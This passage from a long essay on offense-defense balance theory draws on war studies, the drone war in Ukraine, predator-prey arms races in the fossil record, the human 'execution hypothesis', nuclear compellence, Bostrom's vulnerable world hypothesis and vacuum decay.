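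The comparison before and after Napoleon is difficult for two reasons. First, kings after 1815 had to justify their wars to a public that knew monarchies could fall, which gave them another reason for caution. Fearon includes this in his explanation. Second, Van Evera rates the decades after 1815 differently, because European governments gave up mass armies once Napoleon was gone. Fearon replies that everyone still knew how to raise one, and that a rival with only a small army would have been an easy target. Even so, Fearon's figures make it hard to claim that stronger fortifications reliably brought peace, and they raise the possibility that a moderate defensive advantage encourages war by making it survivable.

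### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jack Levy argued in 1984 that the concept of an offense-defense balance was too vague to test. Some writers used it to mean how easily an army could seize territory, while others meant the properties of particular weapons or the incentive to strike first. The same period can favor offense under one definition and defense under another, so two historians could rate it differently without either making a mistake.

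Scholars still disagree about which periods favored defense. Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, says defense dominated the battlefield from late in the American Civil War until near the end of the First World War, while Fearon's method classifies most of those years as a period of relatively strong offense. Hammes says offense has generally dominated conventional battles since 1918, but Van Evera rates the years after 1945 as strongly defensive because he considers whether one great power could conquer another, which nuclear weapons had made nearly impossible.

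In *Grasping the Technological Peace*, the political scientist Keir Lieber challenged the idea that particular inventions favor attack or defense, examining railways, improved artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. Railways do not fit neatly with the usual rule that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. They let attackers move large armies quickly, yet Van Evera counts them as defensive because a retreating army could tear up the track behind it and still bring reinforcements over the rest of its own network. In a later book on the same four cases, Lieber concluded that technology neither causes international conflict nor cures it, and that struggles for power matter more.

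Tanks are a similar case. Many historians think they gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, but analysts in the 1970s and 1980s often judged that defenders had the advantage in Central Europe, where both sides had thousands of them. Fearon attributes this difference to Germany learning to use tanks before its opponents did. That changed the balance of power by making Germany stronger than its rivals, but it did not necessarily make attack easier than defense for everyone.

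In *Military Power* (2004), Stephen Biddle argues that in land warfare, the way armies use their forces affects who wins as much as their size or technology does. Troops who spread out, use cover and coordinate their movement with supporting fire can advance against modern weapons that would destroy a massed attack. Defenders who hold reserves behind several lines can absorb such an advance. In one of his comparisons, the results were the opposite of what equipment alone would suggest. German infantry with very few tanks broke through British lines in March 1918, while a British attack with more than a thousand tanks failed against deep German defenses in July 1944.

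If Biddle is right, a society's safety depends on how well it organizes its defense, whatever technology it has. He didn't see this as a reason to abandon offense-defense theory, which he had already tried to strengthen in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (2001).

Glaser and Kaufmann had an answer to many of these objections. They argued that nobody has to label a tank or a railway as offensive, because military planners already estimate what forces one country would need to defeat another, and the cost ratio follows from those estimates. This works reasonably well for a specific pair of states at a specific time. But Fearon notes that this approach makes it harder to speak of the balance for a whole era, and therefore to explain why some eras had more war than others.

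Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, tested the broader claim statistically. They counted wars and militarized disputes, which include threats and displays of force, across the whole international system over time. They then checked whether the counts moved with the offense-defense balance and whether the balance explained conflict better than rival theories did. The results cast doubt on both. An average for the whole system could hide large differences between pairs of states, so the theory may still hold for particular rivalries. But the selection argument needs an effect large enough to change which kinds of state are common, and an effect that large should be easier to see in a count of the whole system.

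### Deaths, territory and the long run

A more recent dispute began over whether advanced AI would help attackers more than defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argued that people expect new technology to shift the balance dramatically, but that there is little historical evidence of such shifts. His evidence included a graph of global death rates from conflict over several centuries. The rates swing widely from decade to decade but show no clear long-run trend, despite the arrival of industrial weapons, aircraft and nuclear bombs.

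O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replied that deaths don't measure the balance. Easier attack should produce more wars, but easier defense can produce longer ones, as in 1914–1918, so total deaths could stay flat while the balance shifted a great deal. Fearon's figures show that deaths can be badly misleading, since wars were deadlier on average in the more defensive of his two periods.

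O'Keefe suggests looking at changes in territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. So political units have become much larger over the long run, which counts at least somewhat against the view that defense has usually held expansion in check. But territory is an imperfect measure too. A large state can absorb a small one even when defense is strong, and states also grow by settling thinly populated land or by voluntary union.

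He also observes that the worst conflicts have become deadlier. The graph shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people alive, and several per century since. One reader offered a different explanation, that wars used to be local and now involve much of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the global rate.

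In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024), Tabarrok attributes the stability he sees to the fact that defenders can afford to spend more against a new weapon when it threatens more. He considers $10,000 worth of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would buy any protection that costs less than the ships are worth, so it wouldn't simply lose all its carriers.

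This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume defenders will do nothing, but defense may still become expensive. If the best protection costs $9 billion, the navy should buy it to keep its carrier, but it will have lost nearly as much as if the drones had hit. That expense could affect selection as much as a defeat would.

### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Hammes predicted in October 2021 that cheap drones and constant surveillance were about to make defense dominant again on land. He argued that defenders could stay hidden and watch through passive sensors, while attackers would reveal themselves by moving. He thought a defender might soon launch hundreds or thousands of small attack drones at a single brigade. He allowed for exceptions, such as Azerbaijan's 2020 victory over Armenian forces that had prepared for an older kind of war.

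Russia invaded Ukraine four months later. Defenders didn't seem to have much of an advantage in the first year. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv but seized a large area in the south within weeks, and that autumn Ukraine recaptured much of the Kharkiv region within days. The front then moved more slowly. Ukraine's 2023 offensive stalled in minefields and trenches before small drones were as plentiful as they later became, so drones only partly explain the slowdown.

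By 2025, drones had made it dangerous for either side to move troops or vehicles near the front. In June of that year, Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that Russian forces around Kharkiv were advancing about 50 meters a day, slower than the British and French advance on the Somme in 1916. Russia had taken less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory since January 2024 and had suffered enormous casualties. Jones and McCabe attributed the slow advance to layered defenses that combined drones with trenches, mines and artillery.

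Attackers also learned to use drones. Russian drone crews hunted supply trucks behind Ukrainian positions, which could make a trench impossible to hold even if no one stormed it. In early 2025 such attacks helped Russian forces push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. On balance, though, drones seem to have made it harder to capture ground quickly.

Defenses slowed Russia's advance in Ukraine, but both sides were still fighting more than three years after the invasion, much as Fearon's account of indecisive wars would suggest. The same kinds of defenses also protected the territory Russia had already taken, roughly a fifth of Ukraine. Technology that favors whoever holds the ground also favors a conqueror once the conquest is complete. If it arrives during a war, it may preserve the gains of an earlier attack.

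The war also did not quickly shrink Russia's economy. Official figures show growth of around 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024, partly because the government ordered so many weapons. Making shells adds to measured output but does not make a country richer later, and the loss of so many young men will probably weigh on Russia for decades. Because that harm is spread over decades, Russia would have time to attack again before feeling most of it.

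### Eliminated or outgrown?

Van Evera counts only two occasions since 1789 when an unprovoked aggressor overran a great power, both involving France, and six when a great power's own belligerence provoked the attack that overran it. His list of states that brought about their own destruction includes Napoleonic France, Austria-Hungary, Imperial Japan, and Germany under both the Kaiser and Hitler. This suggests that aggression has been riskier than restraint, although he doesn't say how many belligerent powers were not overrun.

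Strong defense played only a limited part in those defeats. It helped exhaust some of the aggressors, but Allied armies ended Hitler's rule by invading Germany, and coalition armies twice marched into Paris to remove Napoleon. If every country had been nearly impossible to invade, these regimes would have conquered less but would also have been much harder to remove.

Fearon's figures on losing governments also suggest that selection against aggressive governments was harsher when attack was more effective. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, when defense was relatively strong, no monarch of a major power lost the throne because of a war. For 1815 to 1975, he cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues which found that 44 percent of governments that started a war and lost it fell violently during the war or within three years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because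 the later one includes minor powers and publics had become less tolerant of failed rulers.

Evidence that peaceful states outgrew conquerors is thinner. None of these studies compares the growth of aggressive and peaceful states under strong and weak defense, as the selection argument requires. The available examples tend to count against the argument. France, Britain and Russia took part in more wars than any other state between 1815 and 1980, many of them colonial wars that posed no danger to their capitals. During the first century of that period, Britain and Russia built the world's two largest empires. Defenses at home gave all three a secure base for attacking people who lacked comparable protection.

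The collapse of the overseas empires in the twentieth century fits the argument better. Van Evera notes that cheap, mass-produced rifles, mortars and mines made guerrilla resistance more effective, and in places such as Algeria and Indochina, France found that holding a colony wasn't worth the effort. European governments largely stopped trying to acquire new colonies. But the former conquerors survived without becoming poor, and gave up a strategy that no longer benefited them. Changing norms, exhaustion after two world wars, and American and Soviet pressure also contributed.

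Japan and West Germany are probably the best examples of less aggressive states doing well. After 1945 both kept their armed forces limited, relied on American protection and became two of the world's largest economies within a few decades. Their safety allowed them to prosper without conquering anyone, as expected under relaxed selection. But removing the old regime in each country had taken a crushing military defeat and a foreign occupation.

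## What do predators, prey and early human weapons show?

Predators and prey have been adapting to each other for more than 500 million years. If better defense tends to remove attackers, some predators should have dwindled as their prey became harder to kill. The comparison with conquest is loose, because a crab doesn't compete with the snails it eats and needs their population to survive. But fossils preserve both armor and the marks of attacks, and they cover a far longer period than records of war.

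### Shells and the animals that break them

*A bottom-up perspective on ecosystem change in Mesozoic oceans* recounts how the paleontologist Geerat Vermeij began with living animals. He noticed that predatory crabs have stronger claws in the tropical Indo-Pacific than in the western Atlantic, and that Indo-Pacific snails have thicker, more crush-resistant shells. He saw a similar pattern over time. Loosely coiled snail shells with wide openings and little ornament were common up to the Triassic period. From the Jurassic, which began about 200 million years ago, sturdier shells with narrow openings and spines increasingly replaced them.

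According to Vermeij's explanation, which became known as the escalation hypothesis, many kinds of prey evolved armor, greater speed or the ability to burrow because their predators became more powerful.

Some of the evidence comes from the scars left when snails survive an attack and mend their shells. Vermeij, Schindel and Zipser (1981), in *Predation Through Geological Time*, found that such repairs were more frequent from the Cretaceous onward than in the Triassic or earlier. Because scars record only failed attacks, more scars could mean that predators attacked more often or that more victims survived. Scars also don't always become more common over time. In the fossil bivalves that *Abundance Is Not Enough* examines, 112 of 538 shells had at least one scar, and the share stayed between about 17 and 22 percent throughout the sequence of rocks.

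Some predatory snails bore through a shell to reach the flesh, and bigger snails make bigger holes, so drill holes in fossil shells indicate the attacker's size. Klompmaker, Kowalewski and colleagues, in *Increase in predator-prey size ratios throughout the Phanerozoic history of marine ecosystems*, confirmed this relationship in living drillers and compiled data on 6,943 drilled fossil shells. The median hole widened from 0.35 millimeters in the Ordovician, more than 440 million years ago, to 3.25 millimeters in the past 2.6 million years. The prey didn't get bigger, and the estimated ratio of predator size to prey size rose 67-fold. Prey became more mobile and more likely to burrow, as the escalation hypothesis predicts, but their predators grew larger instead of disappearing.

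Better food may have helped predators. Klompmaker and colleagues suggest that prey became more abundant and that mollusks, which have more flesh, replaced brachiopods as the usual prey. So attackers can prosper while defenses improve if the rewards of attacking also grow.

Paleontologists disagree about how steady the escalation was. Walker and Brett, in *Post-Paleozoic Patterns in Marine Predation*, found no clear trend in spines and similar armor over the past 66 million years, and no major rise in drilling or shell repair. They note that most shell-crushing animals eat many kinds of food, which may have spread their effect across many prey. Kowalewski and Huntley (2007), in *The Fossil Record of Predation*, compiled records from 196 papers and found that traces of predation increased in bursts over 550 million years. But the increase parallels the number of known genera, so it could simply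 reflect which fossils people have collected.

Sea urchins fit the hypothesis badly. Petsios, Portell and colleagues (2021), in *An asynchronous Mesozoic marine revolution*, looked for drill holes in 263 urchin populations and found that drilling increased around 100 million years after many urchins had started burrowing. Burrowing can't have been a response to that increase, though other predators may have prompted it. The urchins showed no sign of a later response either. Of the 321 holes in the team's own survey, only 11 were incomplete, so a snail that began drilling nearly always got through.

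Predators disappeared at times, but mass extinctions seem to have done more to remove them than armor did. Walker and Brett describe how the placodonts, reptiles that included shell-crushers, died out in the late Triassic crises, and how the end-Cretaceous extinction devastated the marine reptiles. Sea birds and marine mammals later took up similar ways of feeding. This replacement matters more for selection among strategies than the fate of any one lineage, because another lineage may evolve to attack as long as attacking remains a viable way to feed.

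Armor can also protect its owner by driving the predator to other prey. Ishikawa, Kase and Tsutsui (2018), in *Deciphering deterministic factors of predation pressures in deep time*, suggest that drilling predators avoided prey that gave them little in return for an attack. *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* points out that the attacker chooses its target, and the target can't be certain which of its enemies will come. If a crab leaves a well-armored snail and eats its neighbor, the armor has protected the snail without depriving the crab of food.

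### Running for life or for dinner

In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that prey should stay ahead of predators because prey have more to lose in a chase. A rabbit that loses dies and has no more offspring, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection should improve escape faster than pursuit. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle. If it held generally, unequal stakes would give defenders an advantage whatever weapons the two sides had.

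McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, turned the principle into a mathematical model and found that unequal stakes in one encounter don't settle the matter. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds. They measure selection by how much an animal's expected lifespan grows, in proportion, when p shifts slightly in its favor. Their formulas can be rearranged as follows:

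- selection on prey = (share of prey deaths due to this predator) / p
- selection on predators = (share of predator deaths due to failed hunting) / p

Prey are under stronger selection than predators only if predators cause a larger share of prey deaths than hunger causes of predator deaths. Suppose each fox kills 20 rabbits a year, and rabbits die of other causes at a rate of 0.8 a year. Foxes then account for 56 percent of rabbit deaths if there are 20 rabbits per fox, but only 11 percent if there are 200. If hunger causes 30 percent of fox deaths, selection is stronger on the rabbits in the first case and on the foxes in the second.

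Dawkins himself later called this effect the rare-enemy principle. Prey evolve little in response to a predator they seldom meet. Prey usually outnumber predators, often by a lot, so this effect easily overrides the life-dinner principle. McLean and colleagues cite studies of food webs in which traits for catching food typically evolved faster than traits for avoiding capture.

Their second model tracks how the running speeds of both species evolve. When predators were scarce enough, they sometimes became so fast that nearly every attack succeeded. The success rate never fell close to zero, even under conditions that favored prey, because predators that almost always fail are under strong selection to improve. The model keeps both populations at a constant size, so it can't show predators starving to extinction, but it suggests that near-perfect defense is hard to sustain against an attacker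 that can still evolve and has to eat.

### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, which live in western North America, have one of the strongest defenses of any animal. Their skin contains tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison also found in pufferfish, and the most toxic newts have enough to kill 10 to 20 people. The common garter snake still eats them. Some snake populations have evolved resistance through changes to their sodium channels, the proteins in nerve and muscle that the poison blocks, but resistant snakes tend to crawl more slowly.

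Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the toxin in 383 newts and used earlier tests of how much a given dose slowed the local snakes. A snake left with less than 15 percent of its normal speed after eating a newt is helpless or dead, and the newt escapes. A snake that keeps more than 85 percent is essentially unharmed. Between those limits, small differences in toxicity or resistance can affect which animal survives, so each species can still drive the other's evolution.

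More toxic newts generally lived alongside more resistant snakes. But at 10 of the 28 places, the snakes were so resistant that they could eat any local newt without harm. The newts had no comparable advantage at any of the places.

The count of ten to nothing overstates the snakes' success, because at six of the ten places the newts had little or no toxin and the snakes had only the modest resistance of their ancestors. An arms race had probably never started there. The other four places are stronger evidence, because the newts were moderately to highly toxic and the snakes were the most resistant on record. Hanifin and colleagues think that these snakes escaped the arms race, perhaps only once or twice in their history, through changes in one or a few genes. In one population, the extreme resistance comes from a single amino acid substitution.

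This is the opposite of what the life-dinner principle predicts. One possible reason is that the snake also risks death if it swallows too toxic a newt. The newts may also adapt more slowly. *The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts* links the poison to bacteria on their skin, so making more toxin may require more than a change in the newts' own genes.

The poison still protects the newts by being lethal to many other animals that might eat them. But among the newts' potential predators, it favored those best able to overcome it, and it did not make the snakes gentler. A better defense can thus reduce the number of attackers while leaving the remaining ones more capable.

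### Cheap killing and the decline of bullies

Aggression may have declined during human evolution because attack, rather than defense, was easy. Chimpanzee groups have an alpha male who forces the others to submit, but small bands of hunter-gatherers usually don't. The men in these bands treat each other roughly as equals and unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

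Boehm argues that weaker men became able to kill the strongest man at little risk to themselves, and that they killed persistent bullies, who therefore left fewer descendants. A coalition that could kill the most intimidating man in the band could kill anyone, so selfishness and troublemaking became dangerous too. Conditions inside such a band were offense-dominant, meaning that attack was easy relative to defense.

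The primatologist Wrangham (2021) reviews the evidence for this "execution hypothesis" in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*. Starting with the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils, about 315,000 years old, human faces became shorter, molars smaller, bodies lighter and the sexes more alike. Domestic animals differ from their wild ancestors in similar ways, apparently because breeders selected tame ones. Genetic comparisons with Neanderthals provide similar evidence. Wrangham infers that humans have undergone at least 12,000 generations of selection against reactive (hot-tempered) aggression.

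He also notes that executions occur in the historical record of every kind of society. Among hunter-gatherers, the band typically agrees on the killing, and a relative of the victim then carries it out by ambush.

Chimpanzees show why the ability to gang up isn't enough to select against aggression. Boehm collected 13 severe attacks by chimpanzees on males of their own group and thought the gangs were singling out bullies. Wrangham reviewed the same cases and found that alpha males were attackers in six and victims in only three. The fights mostly grew out of rivalry for the top rank, and whoever led the gang ended up as alpha. Wrangham thinks humans differ because language lets them agree on a target and plan a safe killing.

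Others, including the biologist Paul Bingham, think weapons played a larger role. *Early Humans' Egalitarian Politics* argues that a club or sharp stick lets a weak man badly wound a strong one. People learn to use weapons from each other, so the skill can spread through a group far faster than thicker skulls can evolve.

The timing doesn't fit very well. Wrangham points out that people already made sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago and that the earliest known arrows are only 60,000 to 70,000 years old, so no important new weapon coincides with the first signs of domestication. Neanderthals don't show those signs, although *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* presents evidence that they used projectiles much as early modern humans did. And coalitions of lions, wolves or chimpanzees can kill adults of their own species without weapons, as *Hypotheses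 for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* notes.

Weapons can also help domineering people gain power. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* assumes that individuals would first use a new weapon to raise their own rank, and the model becomes egalitarian only when a "gossip" parameter is high enough. Easily made weapons probably restrain domineering people only where many others have them and can agree on whom to use them against. The example of bonobos suggests that coalitions matter more than weapons. Their males are much less aggressive than male chimpanzees, possibly because females band together against violent males.

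The execution hypothesis remains hard to test. Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, quote Wrangham's admission that nobody can calculate how often executions happened in the distant past. They have proposed that shunning bullies could have been enough, but Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that shunning works without a threat of death behind it. Skull injuries are about equally common in Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, at around 5 percent, so they give no direct sign that fighting declined, though hunting accidents complicate the comparison. Wrangham also concedes that he can't explain how language became good enough for conspiracies before domestication began.

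Even if the hypothesis is right, only one kind of aggression declined. The killings selected against hot temper and bullying, but they relied on planned, cooperative violence, which humans still use in war. They may also have favored conformity, because a band could kill someone for being a nuisance or for supposedly bringing bad luck.

The mechanism also depended on the bully being easy to kill. If he could have slept behind an unbreakable door, he would have had much less to fear from his companions. Similarly, monarchs seldom lost their thrones through war when fortresses were strong. Stronger personal defenses might weaken selection against an aggressor when he is one individual among many.

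## Does safety from conquest bring safety from destruction and extortion?

Technology can make conquest very difficult while making destruction and extortion easy. Attackers may want to take what others hold, to destroy it, or to win concessions by threatening to destroy it. To take a city, an army has to enter it, hold it and keep it in working order, but one bomb can destroy it. An extortionist may need only a believable claim to have the bomb.

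### How nuclear weapons protect borders

No country can reliably protect its cities from a large nuclear missile attack. But Jervis argued in the 1980s that nuclear weapons can preserve the status quo much as strong defenses would. If two countries can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, neither can expect to gain from invading the other. The country that wants to move a border has to start the dangerous confrontation, and the country that already holds the land usually cares about it more.

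The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished between the power to seize things and the "power to hurt." An army once had to defeat the opposing army before it could do much harm to the people that army protected. Nuclear missiles removed that step, so even the losing side in a war could destroy the winner's cities.

This kind of protection depends on weapons that survive a surprise attack. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that American war plans leaned much more toward striking first until around the mid-1960s, when both superpowers had secure retaliatory forces. Missile submarines helped make those forces secure because an attacker couldn't expect to find them all at once. If submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have survived fairly unharmed while the less aggressive side perished. Selection would then have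 strongly favored aggression.

Retaliation also requires knowing whom to blame. *Colder Wars*, an essay on conflict between star systems, points out that investigators can trace a nuclear explosion on Earth to its makers through the mix of isotopes in the fallout. An attacker in space might instead redirect a comet within the victim's own solar system toward its planets, which would leave no sign of who had sent it.

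Scholars also disagree about how much safety nuclear weapons have brought, since nuclear-armed states have kept competing for military advantage. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), which reviews recent books by the doubters, finds that even their accounts support one part of Jervis's view, that war is likely to remain rare where leaders fear that fighting could escalate by accident.

### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

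Political scientists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to prevent an action, from compellence, a threat meant to force one. Extortion is a form of compellence. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that compellent threats work best when the challenger could seize the disputed item anyway, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well. They can ruin a disputed province but not occupy it, and a state that used them to win one would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies.

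The two political scientists tested this on 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book, they report that nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. When the target had no nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 16 percent of the time. Harder demands do not seem to explain their lower success rate, since 51 percent of their demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other challengers.

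Good Authority's *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* uses the same data to reach the opposite conclusion, that the nuclear balance is fundamental to which threats succeed. It also reports that nonnuclear challengers since 1945 succeeded in 16 of 69 cases, or 23 percent. So most of the gap between 20 and 32 percent seems to come from threats made before nuclear weapons existed, and the figures don't show that having nuclear weapons makes threats less effective. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* adds that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could bias any comparison.

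Most threats by nuclear states don't involve nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten demands since 1945 that came with an explicit or tacit threat of nuclear use. The three plausible successes were the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which both sides got something, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969.

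Downes and Glaser think surprise explains part of this pattern. A government that expects a nuclear threat can give way before a crisis starts, so the governments that do enter one tend to be determined, and superior weapons no longer predict who wins. Japan, by contrast, went to war before it could take the bomb into account.

These successes are weak evidence that nuclear extortion works. The United States had already used the bomb on Japan and had nearly won the war by other means. The Soviet Union's second demand in 1969 was that China negotiate over their border, a much smaller concession than giving up land. Perkovich (2026) reports that a Soviet writer with KGB connections announced in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear installations were aimed at China's, then added that Moscow showed no noticeable preparations for war. Perkovich reads this as a hint that the Soviet alert was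 mainly diplomatic pressure.

Nuclear powers have often preferred to threaten each other with conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025) quotes Nikita Khrushchev warning an American visitor during the Berlin crises that the Soviet Union would answer one new division in Germany with two, and a mobilization with as many as 200 divisions.

A nuclear arsenal may still help a conqueror by keeping other countries out of the war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and made nuclear threats, the United States and its allies sent weapons but not troops. They had other reasons for caution, so it is hard to know how much the threats mattered. In *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich compares the prominence of nuclear risk that autumn, when Russian forces faced defeat around Kherson, to its prominence during the Cuban missile crisis. Ukraine retook the city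 anyway. Russia's arsenal probably limited the help Ukraine received, but it could not capture or hold ground.

### When a few people can destroy a great deal

Nuclear deterrence has involved a handful of governments, all of which wanted to survive. Bostrom asks what would happen if the power to destroy were much easier to get. In his thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or get rid of all glass and batteries. Some people would use the method out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

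Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world can't reliably solve global problems that involve national security. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means at least 15 percent of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

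Bostrom describes four ways this could happen:

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The glass-and-battery bomb is one example, and an engineered disease could be another.
- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction, as when whoever launches first can win a nuclear war.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a much worse version of global warming. He suspects that a private gain of less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world's population.
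- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden danger, and people cause a disaster by accident even though they are well coordinated. Scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium.

Strong protection against conquest would remove some incentives for a Type-2a attack, because victory would bring less land or wealth. It would not affect people who want destruction for its own sake, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual." He finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide. They may not care about punishment, so deterrence could fail even if the police caught them all.

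Defenses aimed at the weapon itself might work, and Bostrom recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones arrive. But he warns that destruction may keep the advantage in some areas however far technology advances. His general remedy is much more intensive policing and stronger global governance. This is a problem for Assadi's suggestion that strong defense could make a world government unnecessary. Bostrom doesn't argue that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

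### Why destroyers may not die out

Someone who dies destroying a city gains no resources for themselves or their successors. Selection therefore doesn't favor such people, and probably works against them. But selection works over many rounds, and a destroyer with a powerful enough weapon needs to act only once. New destroyers also keep appearing for reasons that have little to do with what happened to earlier ones, such as mental illness or a private grievance.

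Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction, might cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people a future technology would require. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one person to 100,000, the scale spans five powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance of devastation falls by about six percentage points.

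Selection is more effective if the damage stays local, because societies that produce fewer destroyers, or catch them sooner, would then outlast the others and perhaps attract imitators. Sagan and Newman's filter on warlike civilizations relied on each planet being able to ruin only itself. If one destroyer can reach everybody, careful societies are destroyed along with the rest and gain no advantage from their care.

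An attacker can also use destruction to gain resources, by killing a region's inhabitants from a distance and then settling the empty land. When destruction is easier than conquest, an attacker can expand this way without having to fight through the region's defenses, provided the weapon leaves something worth having and the victims can't retaliate.

### Can victims make extortion unprofitable?

Successful extortion brings in resources without conquest, so selection can favor it and others may copy it. Victims could refuse to comply, and a hypothetical example shows when this would work.

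Suppose an extortionist demands 2 from each victim and threatens damage worth 10. The extortionist always carries out the threat when a victim refuses, at a cost to itself of 1. If a share y of victims pay, the extortionist earns an average of 2y − (1 − y), or 3y − 1, per threat. Extortion is therefore profitable if more than a third of victims pay.

If the extortionist can't tell in advance who will refuse, a victim who pays loses 2 and one who refuses loses 10. Refusers help everyone else by making extortion less profitable, but they do worse than payers. If refusal became common enough to end extortion, payers would do just as well as refusers, so the willingness to refuse could still slowly decline, as the willingness to hit back can among Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliators.

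The outcome changes if refusers are easy to recognize and certain not to give in. An extortionist would lose 1 and gain nothing by threatening them, so it would threaten only the payers. Refusers would then lose nothing, and selection would favor refusing. A policy of refusal therefore protects a society best if others believe in it before any threat arrives.

Whether extortion is profitable also depends on the cost of carrying out the threat. In the example, extortion breaks even when a share c/(c + r) of victims pay, where c is that cost and r is the demand. If the cost rises from 1 to 20, extortion loses money unless at least 91 percent pay. If it falls to 0.1, about 5 percent is enough. Victims therefore find it much harder to end extortion by refusing to pay when destruction is cheap. An attacker that enjoys carrying out its threats may not need anyone to pay.

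Nuclear threats have been at the expensive end of this range. *Standoffs* lists about forty demands by nuclear-armed states that targets refused between 1945 and 2001, and none of the refusals led to a nuclear attack. Some led to conventional war, as when Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990 and Afghanistan's Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001. Others did the target little harm. In 1968 North Korea, though much weaker than the United States, refused to release the American spy ship *Pueblo*. It held the crew for eleven months, until it won a concession, an apology that an American general signed after publicly disowning it.

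This record is better evidence about threats that few people believed than about the benefits of firmness. Extortionists might make their threats credible by committing themselves first. National Affairs' *Credible Threats* describes survey experiments that asked British members of parliament and the public to consider a Russian invasion of Estonia. Automating nuclear threats, so that no human would decide whether to carry them out, could make the threats more credible and participants more willing to back down. If both sides can commit themselves this way, the result may depend on who does so first, and two firm commitments could end in a disaster that neither side wanted.

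### Vacuum decay

The most extreme form of destruction would be vacuum decay. In physics, a vacuum is a state in which the fields that fill space are at a local minimum of energy. Ours may be only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. If something created a large enough bubble of lower-energy vacuum, the bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A civilization that triggered this would die along with its neighbors and gain nothing.

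Nobody knows whether this is possible. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) approached 105 physicists and received 20 replies. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6 percent chance that the vacuum is metastable. They then estimated the chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven answered zero, several of them because the violent events of the past 13.7 billion years would already have triggered decay. Five answered 90 percent or more, on the grounds that a sufficiently advanced civilization could do anything physics allows. A mean is a poor summary of such divided answers, and the reported mean of 18.8 percent can't be quite right, since those five answers alone would put it above 22 percent.

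The research group Forethought cites an estimate by Damon Binder that deliberate decay is about 25 percent likely to be possible even with the most advanced technology. *Destroying the universe* gives the same figure and explains how two possible routes contribute to it:

- The Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, is 70 percent likely to be metastable. If it is, a civilization has a 10 percent chance of being able to arrange Higgs particles in the right way, and a 6 percent chance of being able to use tiny black holes instead. Together these give roughly 10 percent.
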